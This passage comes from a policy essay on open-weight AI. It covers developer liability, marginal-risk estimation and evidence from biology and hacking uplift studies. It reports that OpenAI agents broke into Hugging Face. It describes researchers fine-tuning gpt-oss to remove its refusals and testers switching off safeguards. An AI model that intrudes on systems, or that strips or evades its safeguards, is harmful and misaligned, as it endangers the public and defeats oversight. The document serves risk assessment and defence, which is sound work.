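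American law would also have to change. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for defendants who acted maliciously or recklessly. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the smaller attack did $10 million of damage, the award in the example would be 120 times that amount. Judges may sometimes consider harm that could have happened, but they probably would not approve a multiple that high.

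### Whether liability would end free release

Developers who give weights away have a serious objection to a strict rule. It would make them pay for all the harm a model does, though they receive little of the benefit others get from it. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a former novice steals cryptocurrency. He thinks it would be absurd to make the developer pay merely because its model taught the thief to program. A developer that had to pay might stop releasing models that teach well.

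A university might give up even sooner, because it earns nothing from the release and could spend years defending a suit it would eventually win. Small developers would face the same choice. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that proposed reforms would discourage open releases at the frontier, and mentions attempts in California, New York, Rhode Island, Massachusetts and Vermont to codify or expand developers' liability for misuse or modification. If fear of liability stopped every American release, it would have much the same effect as a ban, without the procedural safeguards that courts require for licensing speech. Foreign developers beyond the reach of American courts could keep releasing weights.

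Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, would exempt non-commercial, fully open-source AI for this reason, but admits that openness may increase misuse. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, compares such exemptions to the discredited doctrine that protected charities from being sued for careless injuries. He argues that giving something to the public does not excuse the giver from taking care. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, also opposes special treatment for open-source AI.

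Choi's argument is more convincing for negligence. A victim's injuries are just as serious when the model was free, and reasonable care requires little of a university whose model adds nothing to a criminal's abilities. When a court decides whether a free release was careless, it also counts the release's benefits in its favour. The objection is much stronger against strict liability, which ignores those benefits. Weil answers that governments should pay for them through grants or prizes. Ramakrishnan doubts that officials could subsidise the right abilities of such a versatile technology. Until they do, strict liability would discourage some releases that do more good than harm.

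The cost of defending weak suits remains a problem even under a negligence standard. Judges could reduce that cost by dismissing claims early when the model had no unusual dangerous ability. This would protect most small developers, since few of them can afford to train a frontier model. Someone who fine-tunes one for a dangerous task would still have to be careful.

### Gun makers, California and Europe

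In the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, Congress barred most civil suits against gun makers and sellers for harm caused by other people's misuse of guns. One exception covers companies that knowingly break laws on selling or marketing guns, which is why Mexico had to allege aiding and abetting. AI developers currently have no such general protection. A similar statute for them would defeat most of the negligence claims discussed above, even if the developer had ignored clear evidence of danger.

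California's SB 1047 took nearly the opposite approach. Choi (2024), in *Shifting the focus of AI liability from the systems to the builders*, welcomed the bill's duty of reasonable care, which would have covered both the original model and a "covered model derivative", such as a copy that a stranger had altered. The original developer would have remained responsible for that copy unless the stranger's fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used a great deal of computing power, in which case the copy counted as a new model with a new developer. Removing a model's refusals costs far less than that. The duty concerned harms such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and the state's attorney general would have enforced it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest models without considering whether people used them in risky settings.

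Legislators have since proposed both more and less liability. Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) describes efforts in Congress to hold developers liable for certain outputs. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let people sue developers in federal court on product liability principles. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, would instead protect developers from some suits over mistakes that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make with AI, if the developers published technical details of their models. Because the bill covers professionals' mistakes, it would give an open-weight developer little protection from suits by a criminal's victims. Other proposals would give developers legal protection in return for taking safety steps.

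The European Union has gone further than the United States in treating software as a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for death, injury and some damage to property or data without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but they must still prove a defect. If a defect and a criminal's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the victim by blaming the criminal. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it can also be liable as a manufacturer.

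The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* is therefore too broad when it describes Europe's rules as not applying to open-source software. A university that posted a fully open model would probably be exempt. A company that released a model on K3's terms probably would not be, because its licence restricts large businesses and the release helps it sell access. If a business builds an exempt model into a product it sells, the victim can sue the business but not the university. This is close to the distinction Ramakrishnan draws in American product law, except that an American university could still face a negligence claim. The directive's exemption also leaves European countries' own negligence laws in place.

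### Licences on open weights

Developers often try to prevent misuse through the licence that accompanies the weights. Meta's policy for Llama 2, for example, prohibited certain high-risk uses. But Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that no model creator had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce such terms. The companies had only suspended some accounts, which doesn't stop anyone from using a copy they have already downloaded.

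Henderson and Lemley think the main weakness is that weights are probably not copyrightable. Copyright protects human expression, and weights are largely the functional result of an automated process. A copyright owner can sue anyone who copies a work without permission, including people who never agreed to a licence. Without copyright in the weights, the developer must usually rely on contract, which binds only those who accepted its terms, and someone who downloads the file from a stranger may never have seen them.

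Even a contract claim against the first downloader might fail. Federal copyright law can override state contract law when a contract tries to create something like a copyright that Congress did not grant. Courts disagree about when this happens, and terms against competition look more vulnerable than terms against harmful use. Henderson and Lemley also think the federal laws against computer hacking and breaking digital locks would help little. They would rather have legislators forbid harmful uses than leave private companies to write the rules. The San Francisco City Attorney relied on public law in 2024 when he sued the operators of websites that used altered open-source image models to make fake nudes.

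A licence may still help a developer in a negligence case, as evidence that it tried to discourage misuse, though a jury may give little weight to a rule the developer could not enforce. Many licences also say that the developer accepts no responsibility for harm. A user who agreed to that may have given up some claims, but the patients of a hospital he attacks never agreed to the licence.

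## What marginal risk means and how to estimate it

In a negligence suit over an attack, the court has to decide whether the attacker would have succeeded without the developer's model. Anyone deciding whether to allow a release must ask the same question about attacks that nobody has yet attempted. The answer gives the marginal risk of the release, which is the risk it adds. The fourth premise of the case for free release is that this risk is small.

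Marginal risk is easy to confuse with capability, uplift and total risk. Capability is what a model can do in a test. Uplift is how much having the model raises a particular person's chance of completing a harmful task. Total risk is all the expected harm from a kind of attack, whatever tools the attackers use. A model that can explain how to grow a virus is capable, but it gives no uplift to a virologist who already knows how. It may give a novice a great deal of uplift over a textbook, yet releasing it would add almost no risk if people could already download an equally good model. The total risk could still be high, but blocking the release would do little to reduce it.

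### A formula and an example

A simple formula shows what an estimate needs:

The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm it adds. This equals the number of attempts to cause harm, multiplied by the difference between the success rate with the release and the success rate without it, multiplied by the harm per success, minus the harm that defensive use prevents.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 groups a year try to start an epidemic, that each success does $100 billion of damage, and that the release raises the success rate from 0.2% to 0.3%. The release then adds 50 × 0.1% × $100 billion, or $5 billion, of expected harm a year, before any allowance for defence. The total risk is $15 billion a year, of which $10 billion would exist anyway. Most years would pass without an epidemic, and the release would add one every twenty years on average.

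The estimate also depends on what other developers are about to release. If an equally capable open model would appear in four months anyway, this release would be responsible for only four months of added harm, about $1.7 billion, or a third of the yearly figure.

The formula assumes that the number of attempts stays the same, which may be too optimistic. If the new model encouraged ten more groups to try, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.10 to 0.18 a year, and the added harm would be $8 billion. A better model might also make each successful attack worse.

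The allowance for defence should include only harm that defenders could not have prevented without the model's release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. That counts in favour of releasing GLM-5.2 to the extent that no other available model would have done as well. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

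### The six steps

The usual framework for such estimates comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, who adapted it from the way computer security specialists analyse threats. An analyst should:

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
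4. Give evidence of what open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition, including by using open models themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to check seven earlier studies, which covered phishing, hacking, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, sexual deepfakes and child abuse images. Six were incomplete, so none of those six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk to society, though their findings could still be correct. For example, an open model might give accurate information about a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, but a search engine might find the same information.

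Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two cases themselves. They found a considerable marginal risk from sexual deepfakes, because fine-tuned open models demand much less skill than Photoshop, which people had long used to make them. They judged the marginal risk to be low for finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools for this, there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models for it, and defenders could use the same models on systems they knew better than attackers did.

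The judgement about software was made in early 2024 and rested on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption now looks doubtful. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that two closed models released in April 2026 made some of the largest advances in hacking ability it has seen. An analyst who followed the same six steps today could reach a different answer.

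The framework does not settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that it doesn't compare the risk with the benefits of openness, or include what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed. A release that adds $5 billion of expected harm might still be worth making if it did enough good, though people will disagree about how to compare benefits such as cheaper software with harms such as deaths.

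### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline, meaning the situation without the release, can change the result completely. The table uses the same invented attacks, with 50 attempts a year and a 0.3% success rate after the release.

| What attackers would otherwise use | Success rate without the release | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| The internet only | 0.05% | $12.5 billion |
| A closed model whose safeguards often work | 0.15% | $7.5 billion |
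| The best existing open model | 0.2% | $5 billion |
| An equally capable closed model whose safeguards always fail | 0.3% | None |

The right baseline for a decision about one release is whatever attackers would use without it, which is usually the best tool they can get. Once good open models exist, comparing a new one with the internet alone exaggerates what it adds, but that comparison is still useful for judging how much AI has contributed in total.

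Closed models are the hardest baseline to assess, because their safeguards work some of the time. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed model is safe. Researchers have bypassed these safeguards, and a provider may not be able to tell a criminal looking for software flaws from an engineer trying to fix them. But monitoring may make a closed model less useful to an attacker than an open model of equal ability. Anyone who uses a closed model as the baseline should therefore have evidence of how often attackers get past its safeguards.

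The marginal risk of releasing GLM-5.2 depends on whether criminals could misuse stronger closed models instead. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the greatest hacking ability of any open model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The release may have added nothing for a criminal who could reliably misuse those closed models, but it gave more to one whom their safeguards kept out.

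### How far open models lag

The lag between open and closed models helps estimate how much sooner a release makes an ability freely available. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measures the lag with an index that combines many benchmarks. The average gap on this index was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

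For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted the open model as having caught up if that model beat the older leader in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test is generous, and the lag grows to six months if the open model's estimated score must be higher than the older leader's.

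The actual lag may be even longer. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones, and that closed laboratories do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that some companies hosting open models may run them poorly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

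The lag also varies between abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates a lag of six to seven months for hacking in October 2026. AISI had put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months for open models in its earlier tests. For the invented epidemic, an analyst would need the lag in biological abilities, which a general index does not provide.

These estimates are most useful when the developer of a leading closed model is considering whether to publish its weights, because the lag suggests how long an equally capable open model would take to appear. In the example, a seven-month wait would raise the harm attributable to the release from $1.7 billion to about $2.9 billion. The estimates are much less useful for a model such as K3, which already competes with other open models. Its marginal risk depends on how soon one of those rivals would match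 it, but Epoch's figure measures the distance to closed models. A release can also shorten the wait, since other developers can study the published weights and build on them.

### Small steps and other people's releases

Comparing each release only with the one before can hide a large increase in risk, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. This is the ratchet objection. If five releases in a row each raise the risk by 10%, the risk ends up 61% higher (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). In the example, expected harm would rise from $10 billion to $16.1 billion a year, although no single release added more than $1.5 billion.

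Better defences could offset the increase. If they cut the risk by 10% after each release, the same five releases would leave it about 5% lower than at the start. But an analyst who looks only at the latest step would not see whether defences were keeping up. Using a closed model as the baseline can also make the ratchet worse. An open developer could justify a release by pointing to a closed company's weak safeguards, and the company could then relax them further because people could already get the same help from a free download.

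Officials could instead compare every release with the level of risk on a fixed date, such as January 2026. They would see the whole increase since then, but they would also blame the fifth release for harm that the first four had made possible, and blocking the fifth would not undo the others. It makes more sense to use marginal risk when deciding about one release, and the total increase when deciding how strict the policy should be for the whole series. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, similarly ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

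A developer may argue that withholding its model would change little while others keep publishing theirs. That may well be true of a single release, and the formula accounts for it by counting only the months until the next equally capable model appears. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that competition also puts developers who hold back at a disadvantage.

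But the reply can mislead when several developers rely on it. Suppose two of them are about to publish models that would each raise the success rate to 0.3%. Each can truthfully say that its own release adds no expected harm, because the other model is coming anyway. If neither published, expected harm would be $5 billion a year lower. The reply is therefore much weaker when it comes from a government that can restrict both, or from companies that could agree to wait. Waiting also leaves developers free to release later, whereas a release is permanent. The delay is most useful when defenders can use the time, for example to repair software.

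### Different attackers

The people making the 50 attempts in the example would differ in skill. Suppose novices make 40 of the attempts and trained biologists make ten. The release raises a novice's chance of success from 0.05% to 0.15%, and a biologist's from 0.8% to 0.9%. The average still rises from 0.2% to 0.3%, but novices account for $4 billion of the added $5 billion. Researchers who tested only biologists would see the chance of success rise by an eighth and miss that it had tripled for novices.

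Zhang argues that developers too often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated, which makes their tests hard to interpret or compare. In a master's project, Zhang proposes that testers specify six things about the attacker before they begin: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Medical researchers do something similar when they publish their analysis plan before a trial, so that they cannot adjust the question to suit the results. Readers could not use Zhang's six details to work out how many such attackers exist, but they could see when two studies had tested different threats.

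Attackers can also help each other. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers who can fine-tune a model, professional teams that can modify it extensively, and groups with resources comparable to the original developer's. Since a professional team can post an altered model for anyone to download, an estimate of the risk from novices should assume that they may have access to such a model.

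### Rare disasters

Success rates as low as those in the example are almost impossible to measure directly. A trial that could reliably distinguish 0.2% from 0.3% by the usual statistical standards would need roughly 39,000 attempts in each group, and nobody could ethically run even one attempt. Testers have to measure safer intermediate steps and use the results to estimate the success rate of a real attack. A modest error in that estimate can greatly change the expected harm. If the release raised the success rate by one percentage point instead of a tenth of a point, it would add $50 billion a year in expected harm instead of $5 billion.

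Unlikely possibilities can also matter as much as the best guess. Suppose analysts are 99% confident in the increase of a tenth of a point, but see a 1% chance that the true increase is ten points. That small chance adds another $5 billion a year to the expected harm, so a report that gave only the best guess would omit about half of it. But anyone can invent a small chance of an enormous disaster, so people who rely on one should explain how the disaster would happen and what evidence would make them think it less likely. Kapoor and colleagues left out scenarios in which AI takes control from humans, which they considered speculative, and accept that their framework can't cover risks nobody has yet imagined.

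A steady loss of $5 billion a year also has the same expected harm as a yearly 5% chance of losing $100 billion. Many people would pay more to avoid the risk of disaster, since a society can adjust to a steady loss more easily than to a sudden epidemic. Officials who agree could limit the added probability of a disaster as well as the expected harm.

### How a 2026 framework uses the idea

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, also known as Zhipu. They say that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools, more than two years after Kapoor and colleagues made the same complaint. In their framework, they weigh the setting in which people will use the model, the likely attackers and the model's abilities against society's capacity to withstand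 harm. The same model could therefore be acceptable at one time and too dangerous at another. Open weights become available in every country at once, so an assessor would have to consider the least prepared countries as well as the developer's own.

The framework sets a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones, and judges an open model by what a well-resourced group could get from it after fine-tuning. Z.AI takes this position even though it publishes open weights itself. The level of scrutiny depends on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them should get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only lighter checks.

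That rule saves effort, but it is vulnerable to the ratchet objection. As closed models improve, an open model could remain well below them and still be more dangerous than anything available a year earlier. GLM-5.2 would be a difficult case because it trailed the best closed models in hacking but probably led all other open models. The periodic review of cumulative risk could catch this problem if developers took it seriously. An absolute limit on dangerous abilities would be more dependable because it would not move whenever a company released a stronger closed model.

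### Who should have to prove what

Estimates of marginal risk will often be inconclusive, so the result may depend on who has the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to fund research first and consider further intervention once it shows a significant marginal risk. They also want a strong justification for any rule that heavily burdens open developers. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, say that before releasing an open model, developers should evaluate its risks, including what it can do after someone removes its safeguards.

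Neither side can expect certainty from the tests. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. Zhang also reports that Anthropic said that month it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. Developers could hardly publish any frontier model if they had to prove that its release added no risk. Requiring critics to prove added risk would also be a problem, because they often would not have access to the model until it was too late, and the evidence might come from an attack.

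A fairer arrangement would divide the burden of proof, as courts do when they separate the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade. The developer has the model before anyone else, so it should run the tests and state which attackers and baseline it assumed. The government should then have to justify any restriction, because it would also limit honest users. The greater the potential harm, the less certain the government should have to be. A credible estimate of $5 billion a year in damage from engineered epidemics could justify delaying a release even if the true figure might be much lower, but equally uncertain evidence about phishing emails would not.

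## Evidence on how much open models help attackers and defenders

Researchers estimate how much a model adds to a threat by testing what the model can do by itself or by observing what people manage to do with it. Testing the model is cheaper and much more common, but in biology the two methods have suggested very different levels of danger.

*Will Releasing the Weights of Future Large Language Models Grant Widespread Access to Pandemic Agents?* (2023), one of the first attempts to measure how much AI models help attackers, described a hackathon whose participants questioned two versions of Meta's open model Llama 2 to try to learn how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The ordinary version mostly refused to help, while a version retrained to comply gave some participants nearly all the key information. But no group worked with the internet alone, so it was unclear whether the model had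 helped more than a search engine would. The think tank RAND made that comparison in a randomised exercise with models from the summer of 2023 and found no significant difference in how viable the resulting attack plans were, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Both exercises stopped at plans on paper, and the models were far weaker than today's.

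### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Other developers had mostly reported how often their open models refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker would alter. They imagined a technically skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but could not train such a model from scratch.

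Researchers trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models further until it refused almost no unsafe requests, without making it less capable. They then trained one version to do as well as possible at biology using a web browser, and another to solve competition-style hacking puzzles, with 264 puzzles for practice.

The altered model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of four biology tests that OpenAI runs itself, and did worse on the other three. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, ran four more tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 on these and three to five points better than the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The altered model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

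The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already placed o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to what people could do in biology, but not much beyond what existing open models already allowed. OpenAI considered these findings when it decided to release the model.

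The hacking version hardly improved. Neither it nor o3 could complete any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning a promising approach too soon, rather than to a lack of hacking knowledge. Developers have since worked hard on those weaknesses because the same weaknesses make a model worse at ordinary office work.

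OpenAI was judging its own product, but one shortcut in the study made gpt-oss look worse. The researchers did not give rival open models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already get elsewhere. Other shortcuts could have hidden some of the danger. The training data were fairly small, and the study did not test the model with human users. The researchers also admit that further training on the biological material OpenAI had filtered out might have made the model more capable. They share the worry that a series of small, irreversible steps could bring open models to the High level.

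### Novices in a laboratory

An AI model's good score on a biology test does not show that it could help a beginner keep cells alive in a dish. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models were closed, but the companies' safety classifiers were switched off, so using them was more like using an open model than it would have been for an ordinary customer.

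The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They had no protocol, so they had to find out what to do and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

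Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. That difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but met it among participants who attended nearly every session.

After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than one planned in advance. But the AI users also tended to get further before they failed. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got through.

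An attacker must succeed at each task in turn, so gains on separate tasks could in principle multiply. Three gains of 1.4 times would make overall success 2.7 times as likely. But Hong and colleagues estimated a gain of only 1.3 times for the three core tasks together, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so simple multiplication would have exaggerated the effect here.

The main result is only weak evidence that AI gave no help. When they planned the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Far fewer did, which made even a large effect hard to detect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had roughly a 36% chance of detecting it. The results do count against the most alarming predictions for mid-2025 models. They would be very hard to reconcile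 with a tenfold gain at a typical laboratory task.

Records of participants' activity help explain the modest gain. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show hand movements that are hard to describe in text. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less.

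### Why the trial does not settle the matter for current models

Participants did most of their work with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended. OpenAI's study suggests that soon afterwards a well-funded attacker could have had an open model roughly as good at biology as o3, so the trial is fair evidence about the open models of that time. Developers have since released much stronger open models.

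Some of that progress is in tasks that held the participants back. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading models already match or exceed human experts on a set of biology tasks for AI agents, which includes designing DNA fragments that a laboratory could join together. In one real experiment, OpenAI's o4-mini also wrote a protocol that a laboratory robot successfully followed to assemble DNA. A robot could make up for a beginner's lack of manual skill, though few beginners own one.

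The American developer Reflection AI published newer results for 13 open models in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), released in November with its open model Beam. On the DNA-design task, 11 of them solved all ten problems at least once in three tries. Ten problems make a small test, and scoring them entirely by computer does not prove that the fragments would have worked in a laboratory.

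People also gain more from AI in work they can do on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes a 2026 study that tested novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The review suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers.

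Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. But a model with twice the test score would not necessarily double success in the laboratory, where many of the obstacles were physical. Participants also had it easier than a real attacker would, because the trial supplied an equipped laboratory and simplified some tasks. Measuring how much newer models help would require another laboratory trial, and no comparable one with 2026 models has appeared. Reflection AI has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models.

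### Beam against Kimi K3

Reflection AI did run a smaller trial, on paper, before it released Beam. It recruited 20 people who had no scientific or technical background and no education beyond undergraduate level. Ten used Beam and ten used Moonshot's K3. Each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, the same virus as in the 2023 hackathon, with only the assigned model for help. An expert scored each plan against 14 weighted criteria.

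The ten K3 users averaged 6.6 and the ten Beam users 0.4. Nearly all of that gap came from one K3 user, who scored 56. Eight K3 users and nine Beam users scored zero. Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant and calls the trial one piece of evidence among several, but it still concludes that neither model materially helps novices make a biological weapon.

The trial does not fully support that conclusion. No group worked without a model, so the trial could compare Beam with K3 but not measure how much either one helped. It was also very small. Even if one novice in five could make real progress with a model, there would be an 11% chance that none of ten participants did (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). The one high score may deserve more attention than the average, because a society worried about epidemics has to worry about exceptional users. Someone planning an attack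 would also have much longer than five hours.

Refusals may also explain part of Beam's low score. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while K3 refused no more than 35.9%. If the trial version of Beam refused as often, this may have lowered its users' scores, and an attacker could remove those refusals.

Still, the novices' zeros contrast sharply with the models' exam results. On SecureBio's test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, the 13 open models scored between 48.3% and 61%, and Beam scored highest. A score of 31% was enough to beat the median expert, even though the experts answered questions chosen to suit their own fields. Yet 17 of the 20 novices scored zero with two of these models. Like the laboratory trial, this suggests that exam scores greatly overstate how much a model helps a beginner. They may overstate it less for someone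 who knows what to ask.

### Hacking

Human trials matter less in cybersecurity, because an AI agent can carry out much of an attack itself. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from Britain's AISI, estimates that two leading open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, which ranged from some a data analyst might solve to others that require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

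AISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network of about 20 computers. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, while V4-Pro did worse than a weaker closed model. AISI is less confident in this comparison because it rests on fewer tests. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long task rather than because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step.

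The open models were cheaper to run. A full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either of Anthropic's models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. A lower price lets a criminal try more targets, though V4-Pro achieved less per attempt.

AISI probably slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. The lag is also an average over tasks and cannot be used to predict future lags. Neither open model had matched the advances that closed models made in April 2026.

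CAISI (2026) and its British counterpart then tested Kimi K3 on the same simulated network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On a benchmark of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. K3 never managed to run the attacker's own commands on the target, which is the most serious result, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

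K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. A year earlier, no version of gpt-oss could finish even OpenAI's easy simulated networks without hints. If K3's true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, though ten runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The simulated network had no defenders watching it and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert the owner and spoil the next one. Wallace and colleagues made a similar point about repeated attempts, which are more practical for someone privately searching published code for flaws.

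The testers switched off the system-level safeguards that the American models have in their public versions, to measure the most those models could do. K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack in the tests. The results therefore measure the gap in ability, not the gap in what a criminal could get each model to do.

All these figures measure what models can do in tests, and there is much less information about what criminals have done with the models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found open models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. Altered open image models are the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images, and sexual deepfakes remain the best-documented harm from open weights. Nobody has a comparable count of hacking with open text models. The low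 number of known cases is weak evidence of safety, since developers can't see what people do with downloaded weights.

### Filtering the training data

Casper and colleagues believe that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, and that developers can therefore only hope to make this harder. A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing the relevant documents before training.

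The most encouraging results come from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the paper by Casper and colleagues. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents relevant to biological threats. The models trained without those documents did much worse on tests of knowledge about such threats, but as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, though Casper and colleagues note that it also removed many harmless documents.

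O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous facts supplied to it, for example by a search tool. Filtering may therefore do more to stop a novice who relies on the model's memory than a group that has gathered the right papers. It is also unclear whether the results hold for a frontier model. K3 is about 400 times the size of the models trained in that study, and a larger model may need more thorough filtering or may infer what is missing from related science.

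OpenAI had less success with filtering the training data for gpt-oss. It removed some hazardous material and used about half as much data from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. After both models had been trained not to refuse, they did about equally well on the biology tests. This does not directly contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a collection leaves half of it in place. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work, but that its success may depend on how developers do it. They think it works best for removing a whole scientific field, and less well for niche topics or general tendencies such as toxic language.

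Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out because a model needs largely the same knowledge to attack a program as to repair one, and both are close to ordinary programming. Removing all of it would make the model much less useful.

Developers of open models do not yet consistently filter their training data. Reflection AI removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information from Beam's training data, but has deferred filters for particular harms to future models.

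### What defenders gain

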